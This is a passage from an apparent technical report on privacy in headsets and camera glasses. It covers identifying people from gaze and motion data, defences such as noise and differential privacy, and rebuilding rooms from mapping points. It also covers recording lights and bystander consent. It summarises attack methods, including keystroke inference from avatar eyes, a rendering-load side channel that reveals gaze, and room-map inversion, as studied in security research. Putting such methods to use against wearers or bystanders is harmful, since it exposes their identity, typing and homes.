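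Gaze direction is a series of angles over time and contains no picture. Pupil size is a single measurement for each eye. The pupil widens in dim light and with mental effort or excitement. Light can change its diameter by several millimetres, while effort usually changes it by a fraction of a millimetre. Experimenters therefore keep the brightness constant, but in everyday use it varies, for example when the wearer walks past a window.

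### Fixations and saccades

A *fixation* is a period when the gaze stays almost still, typically for 200 to 300 milliseconds. A *saccade* is the rapid jump from one fixation to the next. Software can tell them apart by how fast the eye is moving.

Suppose the woman in the kitchen looks at her jar and then at the box of tablets, ten degrees to the right. A headset records the horizontal angle of her gaze 100 times a second. The table shows invented readings from around the time her gaze shifts. The software divides each change in angle by 0.01 seconds to get the speed, and counts any movement faster than 30 degrees a second as part of a saccade.

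| Time (ms) | Angle (degrees) | Speed (degrees a second) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 | 0.1 | 10 | Fixation |
| 200 | 0.0 | 10 | Fixation |
| 210 | 2.0 | 200 | Saccade |
| 220 | 6.0 | 400 | Saccade |
| 230 | 9.0 | 300 | Saccade |
| 240 | 10.0 | 100 | Saccade |
| 250 | 10.1 | 10 | Fixation |

A woman might look at a jar for 200 milliseconds and then at some tablets for 600. Between these two fixations, her eyes make a saccade, a quick movement that covers ten degrees in 40 milliseconds, with a top speed of 400 degrees a second. Software can calculate the number and length of fixations, the size and speed of saccades, and the order in which she looked at things.

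Small differences in how people's eyes move can help to identify them. If software has the locations of objects as well as gaze data, it can calculate, for example, that a woman looked at her flatmate's tablets three times as long as at a jar. This doesn't show whether she was curious about her flatmate's health or had trouble reading the label.

### Identifying people by their eye movements

Lohr and colleagues tested how well people can be identified from gaze recordings, using data from 9,202 people, over 20 times as many as in the largest public dataset they list. All three researchers were affiliated with Meta, which supplied the data. The participants wore a headset that tracked gaze about as well as a Quest Pro and recorded it 72 times a second. In the main test, they followed a dot that jumped around the display.

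A neural network turned each five seconds of eye movement into an embedding of 128 numbers, and the software averaged the embeddings from 20 seconds of recording. The researchers trained the network on 6,747 people and tested it on the rest. They mostly tested *verification*, in which the software checks whether someone is the person they claim to be. The software can err by accepting an impostor or by rejecting the right person.

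The table shows how the results depended on the data. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the software accepts impostors at the same rate as it rejects the right person. The last column shows how often the software rejected the right person when its threshold let in only one impostor in 50,000.

| Data given to the network | Equal error rate | Right person rejected |
|---|---|---|
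| Line of sight, left eye | 8.53% | 99.2% |
| Line of sight, both eyes | 3.73% | 93.1% |
| Direction of the eyeball, both eyes | 7.93% | 98.5% |
| Line of sight and direction of the eyeball, both eyes | 0.08% | 17.7% |
| The same, with longer training and four networks combined | 0.04% | 2.4% |

The best result meets the standard of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for secure logins, which allows 3% false rejections at that threshold. False rejections rose with shorter recordings. A single network, trained for somewhat less time than those four, rejected the right person 4.1% of the time with 20 seconds of data and 41.9% of the time with five seconds.

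The large improvement in the fourth row probably comes mostly from a personal correction that the headset measures during calibration, rather than from how people move their eyes. This correction is the angle between the two directions, so a network that receives both can work it out. A network given only the difference between the two directions had an equal error rate of 0.27%, much lower than with the line of sight alone.

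Each participant calibrated the headset only once, so the same correction applied to the recordings used for enrolment and for testing. The network may have recognised people partly by that correction, which would change slightly if they recalibrated on another day. The researchers say their results may be optimistic because each person took part in only one session.

An app that receives only the line of sight would find it harder to recognize its user. Even with longer training, a network using the line of sight from both eyes rejected the right person 76.7% of the time at the strict threshold, which makes it useless for unlocking a headset. But its equal error rate was 2.99%, and an advertiser linking two accounts can tolerate far more mistakes than a bank can.

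As with faces, *identification*, or searching for one person among many, gets harder as the number of candidates grows. Lohr and colleagues tested this with up to about 5,000 people and extrapolated that identification would be no better than guessing at roughly 148,000. That estimate is rough because it covers nearly 30 times as many people as they tested. Aziz and Komogortsev (2025), in *Privacy Enhancement for Gaze Data Using a Noise-Infused Autoencoder*, cite the study as suggesting the opposite, that software could pick out one person among nearly 150,000.

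In one experiment with a laboratory eye tracker, software correctly identified 81.9% of 105 people from a second recording of their gaze, with the data reduced to 250 samples a second. Guessing would have identified fewer than 1%. So a headset could use gaze to tell which member of a household is wearing it, but there is no good evidence that gaze could identify a stranger among millions.

### Interest, fatigue, health, sexual preference and intention

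Claims about what else gaze reveals have weaker support. *SoK* (Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 62 papers on attacks that use movement data from headsets, including eye movements. Of these, 49 studied recognition, eight studied health or physiology, seven studied mental or emotional states, and three studied behaviour, intentions or preferences.

The broader claims often draw on research done outside headsets. *EyeSpy* (Maynard, Amjad and colleagues, 2026) lists studies that used fixations to infer mental workload, personality, emotion, neurological conditions, interests and cultural background. It doesn't give their accuracies, and none of the studies used immersive displays. Maynard and colleagues argue that the findings carry over because the same processes of attention guide the eyes in both settings. This is biologically plausible, but experimenters can show everyone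 the same pictures and compare their reactions, whereas in daily life two people's gaze may differ simply because they are in different rooms.

Gaze data best supports inferences about *interest*, if interest means attention. Even one gaze estimate a second can show which product someone looked at before buying, and for roughly how long. The reason for that attention is harder to infer. Maynard and colleagues imagine an app that displays advertisements for debt relief and infers money worries from long looks. They did not test this, and people also look longer at an advertisement because it is confusing or badly placed.

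Mental workload is easier to study than fatigue, because an experimenter can make a task harder and measure the change. To detect fatigue, software would ideally compare the wearer with her own rested state. That requires more data than one short recording provides, but a headset worn every day could collect it.

A health classifier that does well in a laboratory may do badly in the general population. Suppose software detects 90% of people with a neurological condition and wrongly flags 10% of those without it. In a study where half the participants have the condition, 90% of its positive results are correct. If only 10 of every 1,000 wearers have it, the software flags 9 of those 10 and 99 of the other 990, so about 8% of its positive results are correct.

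The claim about sexual preference needs the most caution. In a laboratory, researchers can show two groups matched pictures at constant brightness and compare their average responses, but a difference between averages does not mean that software can classify one person. Outside the laboratory, a wearer may look at a man because he is talking to her or blocking the door, and her pupils may widen because she has stepped into the shade. Even if such an inference is worthless as evidence, it could be dangerous because an employer or a hostile government might believe it.

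People generally look at a button before pressing it, so gaze is good evidence of what someone will do in the next second. It is much weaker evidence of longer-term intentions, such as whether they will buy a car next month.

### GAZEploit

Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) showed in *GAZEploit* how revealing short-term intention can be. Vision Pro users can type by looking at each key on a virtual keyboard and pinching their fingers. In video calls, the headset shows the wearer as a lifelike avatar called a Persona, which copied their eye movements even while they typed. Apps had no access to the gaze data, but anyone on the call could watch the avatar's eyes.

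The researchers recorded Zoom calls with 30 participants. Their software estimated each participant's gaze from their avatar, found the periods of typing and matched steady looks to keys. With five guesses per keystroke, the software included the correct key 92.1% of the time for messages, 86.1% for email addresses, web addresses and web pages, 77.0% for passwords and 73.0% for passcodes.

If the 77% applied independently to each character, all eight characters of a password would be among the guesses only about 12% of the time, so the figure does not mean that an attacker could read 77% of passwords. Even in those cases, the attacker would still have some 390,000 combinations to try. Ordinary messages are easier to recover because neighbouring letters and words help the attacker guess each letter.

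The researchers told Apple about the problem in April 2024, and Apple fixed it in July with visionOS 1.3 (MacRumors, 2024). The Persona now pauses whenever the virtual keyboard is active, which stops the attack on typing. But an avatar that copies eye movements can still show other people on a call roughly when the wearer looks away to read something.

### Withholding gaze from apps

Apple's main defence is to keep gaze data in the operating system. If the wearer looks at a button and pinches, the app receives her selection, but not a record of what she looked at first. Apple's *Eyes, Hands & Privacy* (2025) promises that eye input does not go to apps, websites or Apple itself. Other headsets share more. According to Maynard and colleagues, the Quest Pro and the Varjo XR-4 can give apps detailed gaze data, while the Galaxy XR has separate permissions for coarse and fine tracking.

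Maynard and colleagues found a way around such restrictions. Many headsets save computing power by drawing full detail only where the wearer is looking, so an object takes more work to draw when she looks at it. Their app moved an invisible object that took a lot of computing power to draw across the display and recorded when the headset slowed down, which indicated where she was looking.

On the Quest Pro, this gave one estimate a second, with average errors of 4.4 degrees horizontally and 2.9 vertically. At one metre, 4.4 degrees is nearly 8 centimetres, which is enough to confuse two jars but not two people sitting apart. The researchers did not test the Vision Pro, although it also draws this way and gives apps performance data.

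A detector recognised the attack reliably in tests, but an attacker could vary the object's path to avoid it. Varjo replied that the attack fell outside its security model, because its customers are businesses and researchers who should run only trusted software. Meta did not reply. Withholding gaze data is still a useful default, because it makes an attacker work much harder for much coarser data.

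### Lowering the sampling rate

A device can also share gaze less often. *Why User Studies and Participant Experience Reporting Matter for VR Motion Privacy?* (2026) gives a formula for this, which it applies to head movement:

*x̃*ₜ = *x*₍⌊t/K⌋K₎

Here *x* is the original position, *x̃* is the version that apps receive, and *t* is the sample number. The software repeats one sample until *K* samples have passed, then takes a new one.

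With *K* = 10, the kitchen recording would drop from 100 fresh samples a second to ten. The saccade would fall between two samples, so its speed and duration would be lost. But three samples would still land on the jar and six on the tablets, so an app could tell which she looked at longer.

Lowering the sampling rate therefore does more to hide who someone is than what interests them. Lohr and colleagues report that earlier studies generally found worse recognition at lower rates, but they found that 72 samples a second can be enough to recognize someone. A rate low enough to hide what someone looks at would also be too low for an assistant to use gaze to identify the object in a spoken question.

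### Adding noise

The simplest kind of noise is a random error added to every gaze sample. If the errors are independent, an attacker can remove much of the noise by averaging, because averaging *n* samples divides the standard deviation of the noise by √*n*. At 72 samples a second, a fixation of 600 milliseconds contains about 43 samples, so averaging them would reduce a standard deviation of three degrees to less than half a degree.

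Aziz and Komogortsev tried a more selective method. Their neural network compresses a short stretch of gaze data into 32 numbers, adds noise to them and reconstructs the signal. The compression discards many details that distinguish one person from another. They then trained a new recognition model on the altered data for each setting, which tested the defence against an attacker prepared for it.

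| Setting | People correctly identified, out of 105 | Average error in predicting gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 81.9% | 1.82 degrees |
| Compression only | 34.3% | 1.17 degrees |
| Compression and some noise | 14.3% | 1.33 degrees |
| Compression and more noise | 10.5% | 1.41 degrees |

The strongest setting shifted gaze by about one degree, or 1.7 centimetres at one metre. This would add to the mistakes gaze tracking already makes on a crowded shelf.

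The last column measures how well software predicted gaze 60 milliseconds ahead. The error fell after the researchers altered the data. Compression smooths out fast movements, which makes them easier to predict, so the lower error probably doesn't mean the data became more useful. Even with this defence, identification was about 11 times better than chance, perhaps because the defence does not hide the timing of eye movements.

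Of the 50 defence papers that Ibragimov and colleagues reviewed, 26 tested the defence only against attackers who did not know about it. Attackers who know about a defence consistently do better, and they can use head movement instead if only the gaze data is protected.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy gives a mathematical limit on what a released result can reveal about one person. A randomised procedure *M* satisfies it if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ only in one person's data, and for every set of possible results *S*,

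Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

The number ε sets how strong the protection is. At ε = 0.1, one person's data can make any result at most about 11% more likely. At ε = 1, it can make a result up to about 2.7 times as likely, and at ε = 10, about 22,000 times as likely, which is almost no protection.

A common method adds random noise whose average size is the largest change one person could make to the result, divided by ε. Suppose a shop wants to know how long 100 headset users looked at a shelf on average, and counts at most ten seconds for each. One person can change the average by at most 0.1 seconds, so at ε = 1 the published figure would be off by about 0.1 seconds on average, a small error. If the shop published a single user's time instead, the noise would average ten seconds, as much as the whole range of possible answers.

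A continuous gaze recording is harder still to protect. At 72 samples a second, a twenty-second recording contains 1,440 samples. If the software divides ε = 1 equally among them and each angle can vary by 100 degrees, the noise added to each angle would average 144,000 degrees. More refined methods need less noise, but *Privacy-preserving Scanpath Comparison for Pervasive Eye Tracking* (2024) reports that the noise often makes the data less useful and that standard methods are vulnerable when successive samples resemble each other, as gaze samples do.

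Researchers have had more success protecting summaries of gaze data. *Privacy-Aware Eye Tracking Using Differential Privacy* (2018) introduced differential privacy to eye tracking, and Maynard and colleagues credit this line of work with hiding identity and gender in summary data while keeping the data useful.

*Differential Privacy for Eye-Tracking Data* (2019) shows that a heat map of where a group looked does not guarantee differential privacy unless noise is added. Someone who already has the data of everyone in the group except one person could subtract it from the total and recover that person's data.

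Differential privacy therefore suits a company that wants to publish statistics on how thousands of people use a headset, but it works poorly for an assistant that has to identify which jar one woman is looking at, because the answer depends entirely on her data.

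## What head movement, hand movement and room maps reveal

Head and hand movement data is harder to keep from apps than gaze data, because most headset apps need head and hand poses to work. In shared virtual spaces, the poses also go to a server and then to other people's headsets, which use them to draw the wearer's avatar. *Why User Studies and Participant Experience Reporting Matter for VR Motion Privacy?* warns that people may treat motion data more casually than video of themselves, although it can be just as identifying.

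### How software recognises someone by their movements

A typical system, such as the one that Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users*, built for players of a virtual-reality game, works in five steps:

1. The headset records the position and orientation of the head and both hand controllers, usually 60 to 144 times a second.
2. Software cuts the recording into one-second windows.
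3. It summarises each window by the minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation of every coordinate. Position takes three numbers and orientation four, so the head and two hands produce 3 × 7 × 5 = 105 features.
4. A classifier, trained on earlier recordings of the same people, estimates how likely each of them is to have made these movements.
5. The software combines the estimates from many windows and names the likeliest person.

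The highest position of the headset gives the wearer's approximate height, and the positions of her hands at full stretch give her reach. The standard deviations of the head and hand positions show how much she moves. Some systems also use speed and acceleration, which capture more of the rhythm of her movements.

For the last step, software can combine the results from each window by taking a majority vote or multiplying the probabilities. Suppose three windows give the right person probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, and another person 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. The products are 0.09 and 0.016, so the software names the right person even though the other person had the higher probability in the second window. In a test on 500 players, software identified the right player 80.1% of the time from one window and 96.6% of the time when it combined windows.

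### From 511 people to 55,541

In 2020, Miller and colleagues identified 511 people with 95% accuracy from five minutes of data, recorded while they watched 360-degree videos in a headset. Nair and colleagues point out that each person's sessions all took place on the same day. They also suspect that the identification relied mostly on body measurements such as height, because watching a video takes little movement.

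Their own data came from Beat Saber, a game in which players slice virtual blocks in time with music. Players who compete on the BeatLeader leaderboard upload a motion recording with each score so others can check that the score is genuine. The researchers obtained nearly 2.7 million recordings from 55,541 players in more than 40 countries. They trained the system on about five minutes of movement per player and tested it on separate sessions, almost always from other days.

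| Movement used to identify a player | Correct player named |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 48.45% |
| 10 seconds | 73.20% |
| 1 minute | 92.78% |
| 100 seconds | 94.33% |

A random guess would be right 0.0018% of the time. The eight most important features, which mostly measure height and reach, contain about 12 bits of information, enough to tell about 4,000 people apart (2¹² = 4,096) but not 55,000. The system also needed habits of movement, which supplied nearly three-quarters of the information it used. It recognised players with at least 100 recordings more than 99.5% of the time and did much worse on those with five or fewer, probably because practice makes movements more consistent.

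The game also made the task easier. All the players sliced the same kinds of block, and the system had 22 extra features describing each block and how the player cut it. Every player in the test was also in the training data. Someone looking for a particular person would also encounter strangers, and a plain classifier always matches a stranger to someone in its training data.

Such recordings are easy to get. *Berkeley Open Extended Reality Recordings 2023 (BOXRR-23)* (2023) contains 4.7 million of them from 105,852 people, mostly Beat Saber players who had posted scores on public leaderboards. Arm movements could therefore identify a player who opens a second account under a false name.

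### Other activities

Recognising the same player in a different game is much harder. In *Movement- and Traffic-based User Identification in Commercial Virtual Reality Applications*, Baldoni, Benhamadi and colleagues (2025) used recordings of 60 people, who each played two of four games. The researchers trained classifiers on the first eight minutes of a game and tested them on the next two minutes. The table gives the best accuracy for each game among 30 players, where guessing would score 3.3%.

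| Game | Movement | Movement, with average height removed | Amount of network traffic only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat Saber | 95.8% | 94.2% | 82.8% |
| Forklift Simulator | 99.7% | 99.2% | 84.2% |
| Cooking Simulator | 81.9% | 78.9% | 83.9% |
| Medal of Honor | 79.2% | 68.3% | 81.7% |

When the researchers trained a classifier on one of a player's games and tested it on the other, accuracy never exceeded 30%.

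The last column covers the data sent between the headset and the computer that drew the pictures. The classifier used only the size and number of the data packets, not their contents. The researchers think the volume of data depends on what the player does, so someone monitoring a network might recognise a player without seeing any movement data. The risk over an ordinary home network could be smaller, because here a cable connected the headset to the computer, and the training and test data came from the same session.

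Schach, Rack and colleagues (2025), in *Motion-Based User Identification across XR and Metaverse Applications*, tested more combinations. They recorded 49 people in four games and a virtual conversation, for 10 to 15 minutes each. Their model turns movement into embeddings and compares them, so it can recognise new people from reference recordings without retraining, an approach that *Versatile User Identification in Extended Reality using Pretrained Similarity-Learning* (2023) had also explored. They tested the model on 17 people who were not in the training data.

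| Reference recording | Correct from one short stretch | Correct over ten minutes | In the top three over ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same app | 83.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Different app | 18.0% | 30.8% | 56.0% |
| Random guess | 5.9% | 5.9% | 17.6% |

The 100% figure overstates the software's accuracy, because each person used each app only once and the software was comparing parts of the same session. Across apps, it did best between two shooting games with similar movements, where it was right more than half the time over ten minutes.

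The poor results across apps may understate the risk. The researchers removed the head's position and kept only changes in the remaining coordinates, so the model had no direct measure of height, which stays the same across apps. However, Baldoni and colleagues also tried classifiers with height data, and those failed across games too. In the 2026 journal version of their paper, Schach and colleagues call the current risk limited but expect it to grow rapidly as models improve.

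*Deep Learning for Virtual Reality User Identification* (Frizzo, Genilotti and colleagues, 2026) cites the Schach study as showing 78.5% accuracy across applications. That figure comes from a test in which the model had reference recordings from every app, including the one it was tested on.

### Other days and other devices

People also move differently from one week to the next. In 2023, Liebers and colleagues followed 15 Beat Saber players for eight weeks. Frizzo and colleagues report that accuracy in that study fell from 86% to 71%, while Baldoni and colleagues report a 38% fall in F-score between the first session and the fourth. They may be citing different measures. Retraining on newer recordings reduced the loss, and a company whose customers use their headsets every day would constantly receive new recordings.

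Frizzo and colleagues tested eight kinds of model on data from 71 people who played Half-Life: Alyx, a shooting game with puzzles, on two different days. They trained the models on data from the first day and tested them on data from the second. Results improved with more data from the second day, and features based on acceleration worked better than those based on position.

Changing the headset seems to affect recognition less than changing the activity. Frizzo and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment that found equal error rates between 1.38% and 7.78% across three headsets. Participants threw a ball each time, so the experiment does not show whether software could recognise someone who changed both headset and activity.

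Most of this research uses hand data, which ordinary camera glasses do not collect directly. A few studies used only head data. *Generating Synthetic Behavioral Populations from XR Motion* (Wang, 2026) lists one that identified 35 people using an everyday augmented-reality app with 97% accuracy, and another that identified 23 people navigating a path with 93% accuracy. Both groups were small. Zhang and colleagues do not accept headset results as direct evidence of what lightweight glasses can do in practice, and the same caution makes sense for privacy risks. As with gaze, motion data might show which member of a household is wearing the glasses, but nobody has shown that it could identify the wearer among a city's population.

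### Age, sex and health

Software that recognises people can also be trained to infer their characteristics. Ibragimov and colleagues explain that an attacker can keep the same data and learning method but replace the names in the training data with labels such as gender. Of the 62 papers on attacks they reviewed, eight described attacks that inferred demographic characteristics.

Some of the evidence is older than modern headsets. Nair and colleagues cite a 2005 study that identified gender from body movement with 79% accuracy, and a 2016 study of eight people that distinguished children from adults with 66% accuracy. *Inferring Private Personal Attributes of Virtual Reality Users* (2023) compares headset recordings from the game Beat Saber with players' survey answers, and reports that simple models could infer more than 40 attributes, including some related to health. The participants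 already played the game, so the models might do worse on people who don't.

A model's accuracy at predicting sex from movement data means little unless researchers also report the accuracy achievable from height alone. Suppose men are on average 13 centimetres taller than women, heights in each group have a standard deviation of 7 centimetres, and the groups are equally large. A program that guessed "man" for everyone above the midpoint would be right about 82% of the time. A more complex model with the same score might be using only height, rather than differences in how men and women move.

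There is less evidence on disability. A headset can measure whether someone is sitting, how far each arm reaches and whether the head shakes. Ibragimov and colleagues list a 2025 system that recognises headset users by subtle head tremors, so the sensors are precise enough to record movements that can also be symptoms. They also list a study that used older adults' head movements to estimate factors associated with cognitive function. But a short reach on one side could result from a stroke, a sore shoulder or carrying a shopping bag. An assistant that people wear every day would collect weeks of recordings, which would distinguish these causes better than one session.

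### Speech and typing

Speaking makes the skull vibrate, and a motion sensor resting on the head can pick up some of that vibration. A sensor can only capture frequencies up to half the number of readings it takes per second, so one that takes 800, as in the model of Aria Gen 2 described earlier, is limited to 400 hertz. That covers the pitch of most adult voices, roughly 85 to 255 hertz, but leaves out most of the higher frequencies that distinguish consonants such as "s" and "f". Software might detect that the wearer is talking, and possibly recognise her or a few expected words, but it would struggle to transcribe a conversation. This matters mainly when an app can access the motion sensors but not the microphone.

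Typing is easier to recover from hand poses, because the hands must move to the keys. An app that receives finger positions while the wearer types on a virtual keyboard could work out much of the text. Baldoni and colleagues note that others could also record or steal a PIN entered with hand controllers. An operating system can prevent this by withholding hand data from apps while its own keyboard is open, much as Apple now pauses the avatar's eyes.

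### Disguising movement

Degrading the data in simple ways gives little protection. The best attacks remain almost perfect when the device adds noise, records fewer frames, rounds the coordinates or leaves some of them out. Averaging removes much of the noise, as it does with gaze data, and ten frames a second are still enough to show how tall someone is.

MetaGuard, a defence that some of the Berkeley researchers behind the Beat Saber study proposed in 2022, changes body measurements instead. It uses differential privacy to choose a false value for traits such as height and arm length, and applies that value consistently through a session. To change height, for example, software can multiply every vertical coordinate *y* by the ratio of the false height *h*′ to the real height *h*:

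*y*′ = *y* × *h*′ / *h*

MetaGuard can disguise a player's height, so a woman 165 centimetres tall could appear to be 172 today and 160 tomorrow. Results from Baldoni and colleagues suggest that this gives limited protection on its own. Removing average height lowered the best identification accuracy by 11 percentage points in Medal of Honor, but by no more than three in the other games. MetaGuard also disguises other measurements, but not the player's habits of movement.

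Learned motion masking is designed to hide those habits too. A neural network alters the player's movements so that they still achieve the same thing, such as slicing a block, but no longer resemble the way that player moves. Its developers, who include several of the same researchers, reported in 2023 that it was more private and more usable than earlier defences such as MetaGuard.

It is unclear how well such methods would work for an assistant. In a fully virtual game, a hand can appear a few centimetres from its real position without much harm. If the woman in the kitchen points at a jar, the same shift could make the assistant select the one next to it. A headset could use the real poses itself and send disguised ones to other people who see her avatar.

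Tests of these defences are also often weak. Ibragimov and colleagues found that users had tried only ten of the 30 defences meant to work during use. Half of the 50 defence papers tested 61 people or fewer, far fewer than the Beat Saber study. Changing the data after recording also gives no protection from whoever controls the headset. Only three of the 50 papers studied ways to interfere with the recording itself, such as wearing shoes that change one's walk, which few people would do every day.

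### What a room map contains

A room map reveals information about everyone who lives there, while motion data is mostly about the wearer. Each depth image from the HoloLens 2 headset used in HoloAssist contains about 254,000 distance measurements. Software can combine such images, taken as the wearer walks around, into a model of the home and measure its floor area, doorways and furniture.

Even without colour, the shapes of objects in a room map can reveal details about a household. A cot suggests a baby, grab rails beside a toilet suggest that someone has difficulty standing, and three beds suggest roughly how many people live there. If the device also keeps a history of head poses, it has a record of which rooms the wearer used and when. The wearer's flatmates can stay out of the camera's view, but they can't easily keep their bedrooms off the map if the wearer walks past their open doors.

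Most apps do not need the full room map. To put a virtual chessboard on a table, for example, an app needs only the height and edges of the tabletop, which the operating system can supply without sharing the rest of the map.

### Rebuilding pictures from points

The maps that devices use for tracking contain far fewer measurements than a depth model, often just scattered points at the corners and edges of objects. *Revealing Scenes by Inverting Structure from Motion Reconstructions* (Pittaluga, Koppal and colleagues, 2019) showed that keeping these points can compromise privacy even after the photographs are deleted. Deleting the photographs had previously seemed a reasonable safeguard.

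Each point in such a map has a position and usually a *descriptor*, a list of numbers that summarises the pattern of light and dark around it. The device uses descriptors to recognise the same point later. To turn the points back into a picture, the researchers chose a viewpoint, calculated where each point would appear from there, and passed the result through three neural networks:

1. One removed points that a wall or a piece of furniture would hide. It classified about nine in ten points correctly in indoor scenes.
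2. Another filled the gaps between the remaining points to produce a rough colour image.
3. The last sharpened the details.

The researchers trained the networks on 441 scenes for which the original photographs were available, and tested them on 139 others. The resulting pictures were detailed enough to show what a room looked like. The method did not need the colours of the points and could produce views from places where no camera had been, so someone with the map could take a virtual tour of the home.

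Removing points from the map would do little to protect privacy. In a related test on features from single photographs, using only a fifth of the features lowered the reconstruction's similarity to the original from 0.631 to 0.539, where 1 means identical. But the networks also have to estimate whatever lies between the points, so a rebuilt kitchen might show a convincing box on the worktop without the real words on its label. Modern image generators could make such estimates look even more like evidence.

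### Replacing points with lines

Speciale and colleagues proposed a defence in the same year. For each point *X* in the map, their method picks a random direction *v* and stores only the line

*X* + *tv*

where *t* can be any number. The point could then be anywhere along the line, and the map looks like a tangle of straws. A device can still use it to find its own position, because a line of sight from the camera to a recognised feature has to cross that feature's line. Each match gives less information than a match with a point would, so the device needs at least six matches instead of three. Pittaluga and colleagues accepted that this could stop their attack.

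In 2021, Chelani and colleagues showed that the lines still give away roughly where the points were. Points on the same surface tend to be close together, so their lines pass close to each other near the original points. If two points are a distance *d* apart and their lines meet at an angle θ, the place where one line comes closest to the other is at most

*d* / sin θ

from the original point. For points 3 centimetres apart and an angle of 30 degrees, that is at most 6 centimetres. One pair of lines could mislead an attacker, who does not know which points were neighbours, but the estimates from many nearby lines cluster around the right place. The attacker can then use the recovered points to rebuild pictures as before, though less accurately.

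Other researchers have since tried drawing lines through pairs of points, replacing points with planes and swapping coordinates between points. In 2024, Chelani and another group of colleagues argued that, with all such schemes, software can learn from the descriptors which points were probably neighbours and then estimate their positions. They concluded that none of the existing geometric disguises should count as privacy-preserving.

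A simpler way to protect a map that only one person's glasses use is never to upload it. This doesn't work for apps that let several people see the same virtual object in a room, or that find a device's position by comparing its camera images with a map on a company's server. Anyone who can read a shared map may be able to reconstruct the room.

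## Whether bystanders can notice recording and refuse it

Disguising a room map or a gaze recording protects people only after a device has captured data about them, but consent should protect them earlier. For a bystander's consent to mean much, she has to notice that a device is recording, understand roughly what will happen to the data, and have a chance to refuse before the device captures her.

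The woman's question about the jar involves four other people. Of these, only the cook could see a recording light, and only if he turned round. The spoken question may be a better warning, since everyone nearby can hear "Hey Meta, what is this?" But a wearer can also take a photo silently by pressing a button on the frame.

### When the light comes on

The only outward sign that Ray-Ban Metas are recording is a white LED on the front of the frame. In Hamburg's tests, which PPC Land describes, the light's behaviour depended on the model and on what the wearer was doing. The first-generation light flashes brightly for about a second when the wearer takes a photo. During video, it alternates between dim and bright, while the second-generation light alternates between off and bright, which is somewhat easier to notice. When the wearer asks Meta AI about the surroundings, the first-generation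 light glows dimly and the second-generation light does not come on.

The last result matters most for assistants because the newer glasses give bystanders less notice of AI queries than the older model does. A woman wearing the newer pair could send Meta a picture of the cook with no light to warn him.

The investigators found that even when the light was on, usually only people close to the wearer and looking almost straight at the frame could recognise it. It was practically invisible outdoors or in direct sunlight. Nicolaus notes that the authority's report does not make clear which distances and angles the investigators tested, so their result can't be turned into a range in metres.

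Recording LEDs are hard to notice partly for optical reasons. The light that reaches a bystander's eye falls with the square of the distance, so at five metres it is a twenty-fifth of what it is at one metre. These LEDs also tend to shine mostly forwards, and sunlight reduces their contrast by brightening the frame around them.

A one-second flash is also easy to miss. Suppose the cook glances at the wearer for one second in every ten. A flash at a random moment would overlap with one of his glances about 20% of the time. Even if he saw it, he would learn about the photo too late to refuse it, whereas with video he could still object to the rest of the recording.

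### A second German test with the opposite result

The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator that can ban recording devices disguised as everyday objects, came to a different conclusion. Its staff examined several Ray-Ban Meta models from various distances and in various lighting, and decided that an uninvolved person up to five metres away could clearly tell that the glasses were recording. Nicolaus (2026), in *Debatte um Smart Glasses*, reports that the agency would not show journalists its record of the inspection and had no plans to publish it. Thomas Fuchs, who heads the Hamburg authority, said that he could understand the decision in the abstract but could also have imagined a different one.

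Both authorities could have described what they saw accurately. An inspector who knows where the light is will find it more easily than someone who is cooking and doesn't suspect a camera. The results would also differ if the Bundesnetzagentur checked only photo and video recording, because it would have missed the AI queries that the second generation does not signal.

A better test would put unsuspecting people near a wearer and count how many noticed the recording. Neither authority is known to have done this. *In Focus, Out of Privacy* (Bhardwaj, Ponticello and colleagues, 2024) studied 15 people who wore camera glasses and kept a diary. The wearers considered the indicators ineffective and thought the glasses' appearance hid the technology from people who did not know about it. However, wearers' diaries can't show how often bystanders notice.

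Regulators have already changed the light once. After Ireland's data protection authority criticised the light on the 2021 Ray-Ban Stories, Meta made it larger.

### Tampering, and the designs of 2026

Ray-Ban Meta glasses have a sensor that should stop the camera from recording when something covers the recording light. Hamburg's investigators showed that the camera could still record with the light covered. According to TechRadar's *'Not easily visible… particularly outdoors and in direct sunlight'*, tests confirmed that new firmware fixes this weakness.

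In July 2026, Meta announced a further update to the second-generation glasses that shuts off the camera if they detect that someone has tampered with or destroyed the light. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses*, reports that the company is also removing Facebook Marketplace listings from people who offer to disable the light, and may ban or sue them. These measures address wearers who want to record secretly, but don't help a bystander who can't see a working light in the sun.

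The same week, the Financial Times reported that Meta was testing "super-sensing" glasses that would record sound continuously and take a photo every few seconds, so that wearers could later ask about what they had seen or heard. Executives had discussed leaving the light off while these features ran, though the plan could change. Meta would not store the raw recordings, and wearers could not open them. That would limit disclosure of the recordings, but with the light off, bystanders would have no sign that they were being recorded. Keeping the light on all day would not help much, since people would soon learn to ignore it.

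KSL reports that Google describes the light on its glasses as tamper-resistant. The light makes secret recording harder, and redacting faces in Gemini queries limits what the assistant receives, but neither lets a bystander refuse to be recorded. Juston Payne, a product manager at Google, said that telling people about nearby glasses can be "weirdly disempowering", because they don't know what to do next.

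*Big Brother is watching* (2026), a report by the German human rights group HateAid, calls on governments to set binding design rules meant to stop wearers from filming people without their knowledge.

### Knowing what happens to the data

A bystander who sees a white light can't tell whether a picture will stay on the wearer's phone, go to an AI model or be seen by a contractor in Nairobi. This is one reason the Hamburg authority considers the light insufficient. Reuter quotes its view that wearers would also have to use pictograms or speak to the people around them.

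In the kitchen, the wearer could say, "I'm asking Meta about this jar. You're in the picture, it's going to their servers, and they might use it for training." This takes about ten seconds and gives the cook a real choice if the wearer says it before asking her question. But many wearers don't know where their data goes, and even Hamburg's investigators could not find out everything the app sent to Meta.

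*The connected gaze*, a study by the sociologist Bruna for the European Data Protection Board, found that people's understanding of the glasses was very unequal. Bruna interviewed seven users and 15 non-users between March and August 2026. The non-users included rural people and people with less education or cultural knowledge, whom surveys of technology enthusiasts tend to miss. A sample of 22 can't show how common a view is, but the interviews suggest that the people least able to interpret the light may also be the least able to object.

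### What bystanders and wearers say they want

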